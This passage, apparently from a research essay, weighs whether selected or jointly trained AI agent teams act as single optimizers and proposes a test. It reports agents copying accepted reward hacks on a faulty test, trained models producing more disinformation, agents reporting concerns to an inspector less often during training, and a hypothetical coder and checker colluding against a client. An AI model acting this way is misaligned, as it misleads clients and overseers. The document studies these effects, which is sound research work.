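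Zarov and colleagues extend this approach to a whole organization. If the coder spoils a good plan, training discourages both the plan and the code, and only many repetitions can separate their effects. They note that another system's developers, those behind Kimi K2.5, trained only the coordinating agent and kept the others fixed, partly because it was unclear which agent deserved the credit. A coordinator trained this way can learn to work around a bad checker but cannot improve it.

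Joint training also makes it harder to say that no agent pursues the overall goal. Zarov and colleagues' agents all run on the same weights and differ only in their instructions and what they have seen so far. The researchers compare the weights to a gene pool. Every agent's instructions include information about the task, and training rewards every agent for the joint result, so the planner, coder and checker might each learn to pursue that result directly. Such a collective could become an optimizer in the way a company does when its whole staff wants it to succeed, which is not the case Alchian and Friedman were trying to explain.

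### Is evolution a good guide?

Quintin Pope (2023) argues in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* that people are mistaken to use human evolution, as they often do, to argue about what selection will produce in AI. He estimates that a human brain makes about 1.2 billion learning updates in a 20-year generation. Evolution then makes one small adjustment to the species' genes, and everything the individual learned is lost except what culture passes on. AI training has no such imbalance, because it adjusts the working system directly at each step. Pope concludes that the difference between what evolution favored and what people want is no evidence about whether AI systems will want what their developers intend.

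This is a good objection to treating gradient training as a fast version of evolution. It applies less clearly to a search over team designs, in which each team might learn a lot on the job before the developer scores and discards it. Pope expects developers to avoid extreme versions of such a search because they waste computing power. The economists' argument also doesn't depend on the comparison to evolution, as Alchian insisted to Penrose.

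Steven Byrnes (2021), in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, questions how much of the design work selection will do. He says the analogy with evolution requires three things:

- An automated outer process searches for an inner program.
- The outer process does most of the design work.
- The inner program is intelligent by itself, without the outer process continuing to run.

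Byrnes doubted that human-level AI would come about in a way that met all three. He expected people to write the learning algorithm themselves and use automated search, at most, to adjust a few of its settings. He preferred to compare the human genome to the programmers' code, and a person's lifetime of learning to the training run.

His account fits the team of three well. The developer chose the roles, and selection only set the checker's standard, so much of the team's apparent purpose came from a person who already knew what a programming team needs. His account fits Zarov and colleagues' system less well, because there the CEO agent decides how many specialists to hire, what they will do and which tools they can use, so training can affect the organization's structure too.

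The third requirement matters most for the claim about collectives. A firm faces market selection for as long as it exists, but a developer may stop training a team of AI agents once the team is in use. Selection then no longer corrects what the team does outside the tested range.

### Would the group have a single goal?

Even a group of perfect optimizers may not act as a single optimizer. Wentworth once argued that a market of traders who each maximize utility has no utility function of its own, although nobody can exploit it with a series of losing trades. *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) explains how Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety research group, convinced Wentworth that his argument was wrong.

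In their example, two people share a pizza and each can veto a change of topping. The first prefers pepperoni to mushroom and mushroom to anchovy. The second prefers anchovy to pepperoni and pepperoni to mushroom. They would agree to replace mushroom with pepperoni, but the first vetoes any change to anchovy and the second vetoes any change from it. No utility function describes the pair's preferences. If two toppings are equally good whenever the pair would veto a change in either direction, anchovy is equal to both mushroom and pepperoni, yet the pair prefers pepperoni to mushroom.

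Soares replied that the two could make a contract. Suppose they start with mushroom or anchovy, with equal probability, and someone then offers them either anchovy or pepperoni, also with equal probability. Under the contract, each gives up the veto that would block a trade.

| | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni |
|---|---|---|---|
| With vetoes | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| With the contract | 0% | 50% | 50% |

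They get anchovy as often as before, but they now get pepperoni, which both prefer, instead of mushroom. The pair now consistently ranks pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom, as a single optimizer could. If some offers are more common than others, the two can balance the deal by giving up a veto only with a certain probability. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a group of optimizers has an incentive to become a single optimizer. They acknowledge that the argument may fail if the members expect different offers or if bargaining breaks down.

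The reply applies only to agents that can notice such a gain and keep to an agreement. The original planner, coder and checker cannot, because they follow fixed rules. More capable agents might do both, but their contract would serve their own goals. If training has taught the coder to aim for more pages of code and the checker to aim for more flags, both could gain if the coder left easy faults for the checker to find. The team would then be closer to a single optimizer but worse for the client. The developer would still need to select on the joint result to remove teams that make such deals.

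A group can also have a goal without any contract. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) treats a group as one agent if an observer can predict its joint behavior by assuming that it rationally pursues a goal. Its example is an actor-critic system, a common design in which the critic predicts the reward from each action and the actor takes the action with the highest prediction. The critic's only objective is accuracy and the actor's is a high prediction, yet together they maximize the reward. If one action pays $3 and another pays $1, an accurate critic leads the actor to choose the first. If the payoffs are later reversed, the critic corrects its predictions and the actor switches.

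Jørgensen and colleagues count something as an agent in a non-trivial sense only if it would behave differently in some other circumstances, because any behavior fits an agent that is indifferent to every outcome. The programming team with its moderate checker does not change its behavior when a client starts deducting $30 for each fault. It would change only if the developer tested the four checkers again and replaced the moderate one. In that case, the team acts like a single optimizer only in combination with the developer's search.

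## What selected and trained AI collectives have done

Since 2025, researchers have run several experiments that bear on the claim about collectives. Three selected or trained a whole team of AI agents on its joint result. The others studied single agents, or teams that nobody had selected, so each bears on only one step of the argument. In each case, it matters whether the score rose, whether the team's behavior still promoted it outside the tested range, and whether the agents came to pursue it themselves.

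### Survivors that did not know the rules

The simplest experiment resembles Alchian's story of the travelers. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, gave arithmetic problems to 20 agents that all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each question. Each agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In the other, errors were free, but agents paid 1 unit for every token (a word or part of a word) they wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, with a reworded copy of the prompt of one of the five most profitable agents. Nobody told the agents about the payments, and they had no memory of earlier rounds.

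| Market | Accuracy, round 1 | Accuracy, round 25 | Tokens per answer, round 1 | Tokens per answer, round 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for errors | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| No payments, random replacement | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

The last row shows a control that removed agents and kept prompts at random. Accuracy rose there too, though not significantly over ten runs, so rewording the prompts may explain part of the rise to 94 percent, but it can't explain the fall to 10 percent. By the end, prompts in the market that charged for tokens contained lines such as "You are a silent calculator".

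Selection changed the agents' behavior without any of them trying to survive, but it did not produce profit maximizers in 25 rounds. An agent that writes 160 tokens per answer still loses 60 units a round, so the average agent in that market was heading for bankruptcy.

Pilgrim and colleagues did not move the survivors to the other market. At 10 percent accuracy, an agent that pays fines for errors would lose an average of 350 units a round and go bankrupt after about three rounds. But such a move would test the claim fairly only if someone told the agents about the new rule, because even a perfect optimizer needs to know what it is optimizing. Because the experiment selected single agents, it illustrates how selection works but doesn't test the claim about teams.

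### A team whose members pay each other

Qi, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Economy of Minds*, applied market selection to teams of agents. Each agent could do only part of a job, such as planning a solution, carrying it out or checking it. At each step, the agents suited to the situation made fixed bids for the right to act. The highest bidder acted and paid its bid to the agent that had acted before it. Any reward for the result went to the agent acting when the reward arrived.

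Suppose a planner bids $1, an executor bids $3 and a verifier bids $5, and a correct solution pays $10.

| Agent | Pays | Profit if the solution is right | Profit if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | $1 | $2 | $2 |
| Executor | $3 | $2 | $2 |
| Verifier | $5 | $5 | −$5 |

If the solutions keep failing, the verifier goes bankrupt. The executor then has nobody to pay it and loses $3 on each failure, so the losses eventually reach the planner too. A market that selects only among whole firms can't assign losses to individual members in this way.

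New variants replaced bankrupt agents, and the richest agents supplied prompts for others. With the model Llama-3.1-8B, the share of math problems the team solved rose from 15.9 percent to 57.0 percent in the best run. The same model working alone solved 51.9 percent, more than the teams' average of 43.9 percent across runs. On questions about company filings, the teams averaged 52.5 percent and a single agent 45.0 percent. The teams' average fell to 26.0 percent without new variants to replace bankrupt agents, and to 33.5 percent without copies of successful agents. Both results fit the economists' view that selection needs variety and retention.

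Training was also path dependent. Teams that began with easy math problems finished at about 57 percent, and those that began with hard ones finished at about 47 percent.

Qi and colleagues also added an agent that could use all the research tools, to see whether it would take over. It multiplied briefly and then shrank back to a single copy, while some single-tool specialists grew to between five and eight copies each. Selection kept most of the agents specialized. Some of them may still have pursued the overall goal, since a language model shown a math problem presumably tries to help solve it.

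For the final tests, Qi and colleagues froze the teams and turned off the payments, but kept the same kinds of problem and measure of success. The results show that market selection can build a useful team, but not what the team would do if the reward changed.

### New tasks

Zarov and colleagues trained their organization of a CEO agent and its specialists on 147 kinds of task and tested it on 16 benchmarks kept out of training. The average score on these benchmarks rose from 46.3 to 51.8 percent during training, with gains on 12 of the 16. This is the most direct evidence that training a team on its joint result can help it with tasks it has not seen.

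It is less clear how much of the success comes from teamwork. After training, the organization with eight specialists beat the same model working alone by an average of 3.6 points. But when the single agent had to write as many tokens as the organization, it made up about four fifths of the difference. Eight agents that never communicated, plus a ninth run of the model to choose among their answers, came within a point of the organization on average. The organization's main advantage was speed, since it took about a third as long as the single agent that wrote the same number of tokens.

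Training probably taught the model how to work in an organization. When Zarov and colleagues put two other models into the same setup without this training, each scored lower on average than it did alone.

In *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision*, Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026) also searched over team designs. A model wrote instructions for a team of its own copies, ran the team, compared the result with the best one so far, and revised the instructions. It then trained on records of the best teams' work and repeated the process. After two cycles, outside judges preferred the trained model's work to the original model's in 69.9 percent of comparisons on three new research tasks. The trained model also improved on four public tests of research skills. The gains did not extend to Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line. The score there went from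 37.3 percent to 35.2 percent, a difference that could be chance.

A higher score on new tasks doesn't show that a team acts as a single optimizer, because a team with better habits would also score higher. The two explanations predict different results when the best habit changes.

### Games with separate payoffs

Zarov and colleagues put agents from their organization into several games that were not part of training. In one, the stag hunt, each of eight agents chose to hunt either a stag or a hare. A hare was always worth 4 tokens. The stag was worth more, but only if at least six agents chose it. The group does best when everyone hunts the stag, but the share of agents that did so fell from 98 percent early in training to 56 percent at the end. The agents' written reasoning included concerns that too few of the others would join them.

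In another game, agents could keep their money or contribute to a pool that benefited everyone. Average contributions peaked at 81 percent halfway through training, fell to 31 percent and then recovered to about half. When the agents could punish each other, they contributed at least 94 percent throughout.

A single optimizer for the group's total would hunt the stag and contribute everything. These agents did not, even though they all ran on the same weights and had shared one reward for most of their training. But the games rewarded each agent separately, so the agents were not failing at the objective they had trained on. The results count against the broader idea that training on joint outcomes makes agents act in the interest of whatever group they are in.

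When the agents did share a reward, the percentage of teams in which a specialist planned or offered to help a teammate rose from 10 to nearly 60 during training. The agents may have come to pursue the joint result in the setting where it was rewarded, or they may only have learned that helping usually works there. It is unclear from the games which happened, because the payoffs and the task changed together.

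Even at the end of training, identical agents can be far from acting as a single agent. In a story about a trapped crew of eight, two had to leave so that the air would last for the others. In 2 of 30 runs, the agents drew lots, but most of those chosen refused to go, nobody else volunteered, and the air ran out.

### What the score left out

Selection can also change behavior that isn't scored. In Pilgrim and colleagues' second market, errors carried no penalty, but accuracy still collapsed because selection favored agents that wrote less, and those agents also calculated worse.

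El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, found something similar when they trained two small models to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages, 20 simulated readers chose between them, and the model trained on the winner. In one version, it also learned to predict the readers' comments.

The trained models did a little better on new subjects. The largest gain was for one model's social media posts, which beat the untrained model's posts in 57.5 percent of contests. After training, the share of that model's posts that contained disinformation rose from 1.7 to 4.8 percent. Harmful behavior increased in nine of ten combinations of model and behavior, even though the models had instructions to be truthful. The exception was the other model's social media posts, where the share containing disinformation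 fell from 7.8 to 5.5 percent.

Some of the increases were small, and they did not always help the models win. The share of one model's sales pitches that were misleading rose from 0.9 to 1.4 percent, with almost no change in its success. But the training taught at least one of the models to please real customers, who preferred its new pitches in 56.2 percent of 925 comparisons. El and Zou studied single models, so their experiment illustrates only how selection on an audience's choices can favor claims the audience can't check.

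The organization that Zarov and colleagues trained also changed in ways that its score did not measure. In one test, agents could take control from a human committee, but none did so in 300 runs. Early in training, agents in every run of this test reported a concern to an independent inspector, but from the halfway point they did so in at most 7 percent of runs. In a second test, about a cyberattack, reporting fell from 77 percent of runs to zero. In a third, about an unsafe product, it fell and then largely recovered. Zarov and colleagues suspect that reporting declined because training never rewarded it, but they did not test this. Reporting would decline whether the agents were optimizing the task score or had merely lost an unrewarded habit.

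### Teams that nobody selected

A team can also fall short of its members. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked a single agent, and then a team of one manager and eight coders running on the same model, to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient, but it could not do both. There were 28 cases among 100 patients, so meeting the 95 percent target meant treating at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Discharging the rest cost $500 each, which brought the average to at least $1,445 per patient.

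With the most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, the team's program had a catch rate 59 percentage points below that of the single agent's program. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. In a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points. An observer therefore couldn't predict a team's behavior from how its model behaved as a single agent, or from how the team behaved on another task.

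The records of the teams' work suggest that they caught fewer cases because their agents were less likely to run the finished program on real data, notice that it was missing patients, and try to fix it. Each coder focused on its own module, and often nobody checked whether the whole program was missing patients. Catching fewer cases also saved money, so the teams could instead have cared more about cost, but the differences in testing and fixing statistically account for 84 percent of the gap in the sepsis task.

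Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably help. The most dependable remedy was to give everyone a written safety specification and make one coder responsible for the whole program's safety, with authority to change anyone's code. A developer who tried all these designs and kept the one that caught the most cases would probably have chosen a similar one. Selection could then make the team act as if it cared about the patients, but largely by choosing a design that made one agent responsible for safety.

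### Copying whatever passed

Alchian expected firms to imitate successful rivals, and AI agents readily do the same. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by breaking the rules. Of the agents that worked alone, 7 percent cheated. Others could read their teammates' code and see whether each submission had been accepted or rejected. Of those that saw an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

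The label was only one influence on the agents. After an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat, 34 percent of the agents that saw a cheat still cheated. The model also mattered, since Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

This is imitation without selection, because the models' weights never changed and no agent went out of business. The agents copied what had passed the check, whether or not it was what the client wanted. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a new problem 70 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for agents that had first seen an empty record. But the habit faded quickly. When a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, the rate fell to 39 percent. The cheating would last longer if a developer used the accepted work to train later agents.

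### Agents told to make money

Other researchers have put AI agents in charge of simulated businesses. In Shi, Li and colleagues' *AutoVend* (2026), one agent managed 20 vending machines for 180 simulated days, and four of the five models did worse than a simple rule for managing stock. In Xie, Zhang and Xing's *Business Arena* (2026), agents ran an import and export shop, and the best model finished far behind strategies that people had designed. These agents pursued profit but didn't maximize it, unlike the workshop owner who charges the most profitable price out of habit.

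*Agent Bazaar* (2026) describes a market in which five firms run by AI agents compete for 365 simulated days. The agents mostly failed to keep prices high enough for the firms to survive. Firms run by Claude Sonnet 4.6 were the exception, avoiding bankruptcy and charging an average of 1.94 times their costs. Their survival depended on rivals not undercutting them, so it is weak evidence that any of them had found the best price.

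### The missing experiment

None of these studies selects a team for one objective, changes the conditions, and compares the team with a single agent trained for the same objective. Zarov and colleagues say they lacked the computing power to train a single agent on the same tasks. Lee and colleagues came closer by training one copy of a model on records of teams at work and another on about 1.4 times as much material from single agents. The copy trained on team records beat the original model in 68.3 percent of comparisons, and the other copy did so in 64.0 percent. But four of the five test tasks were also training tasks, and the objective never changed.

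The programming team of a planner, a coder and a checker shows how a fuller test could work. A developer would select the team on its earnings from clients who deduct $3 for each faulty piece. With the same computing budget, the developer would train one agent to do the whole job for those clients, until it earned as much as the team, $210. The developer would then stop all selection and training and bring in a client who deducts $30, with the new terms written into the job description. The result to measure is

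adaptation = (actual earnings − earnings from the old behavior) / (best possible earnings − earnings from the old behavior)

If the old behavior loses $60 and the best available behavior earns $150, a team that earns $45 has an adaptation score of 0.5.

| Team's score | Single agent's score | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Near 1 | Near 1 | The team acts as an optimizer, at least for this change |
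| Near 0 | Near 1 | The team matched an optimizer only within the tested range |
| Near 0 | Near 0 | The training was too narrow for either to adapt |

A high score would not show whether any agent in the team was pursuing the client's goal. To find out, the developer could show the new terms to one agent at a time. If the team adapts only when the checker sees them, the checker is doing the optimizing. The developer could also offer the checker a bonus for each flag it raises and see whether it declines to raise flags that would cost the team money. The agents should have separate weights, so that training the planner does not also train the checker.

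Researchers could run a smaller version with systems they already have. Qi and colleagues would only need to change the reward after freezing their teams. Pilgrim and colleagues could tell the agents that calculate without showing their work that each error now carries a penalty of 500 units, and see whether they start showing it. For a test in a market, *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) simulates a coffee trade in which one model runs a roaster and a fixed model runs the other five firms. A researcher could have a team run the roaster, then a single agent, and change how the other firms behave.

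A team's old habits might happen to suit one new set of conditions, so the developer should also try a shorter deadline, a coder that makes twice as many mistakes, and a client who values speed over quality. Before each trial, the developer should write down what an optimizer would do, so that nobody can fit the prediction to the result afterward.
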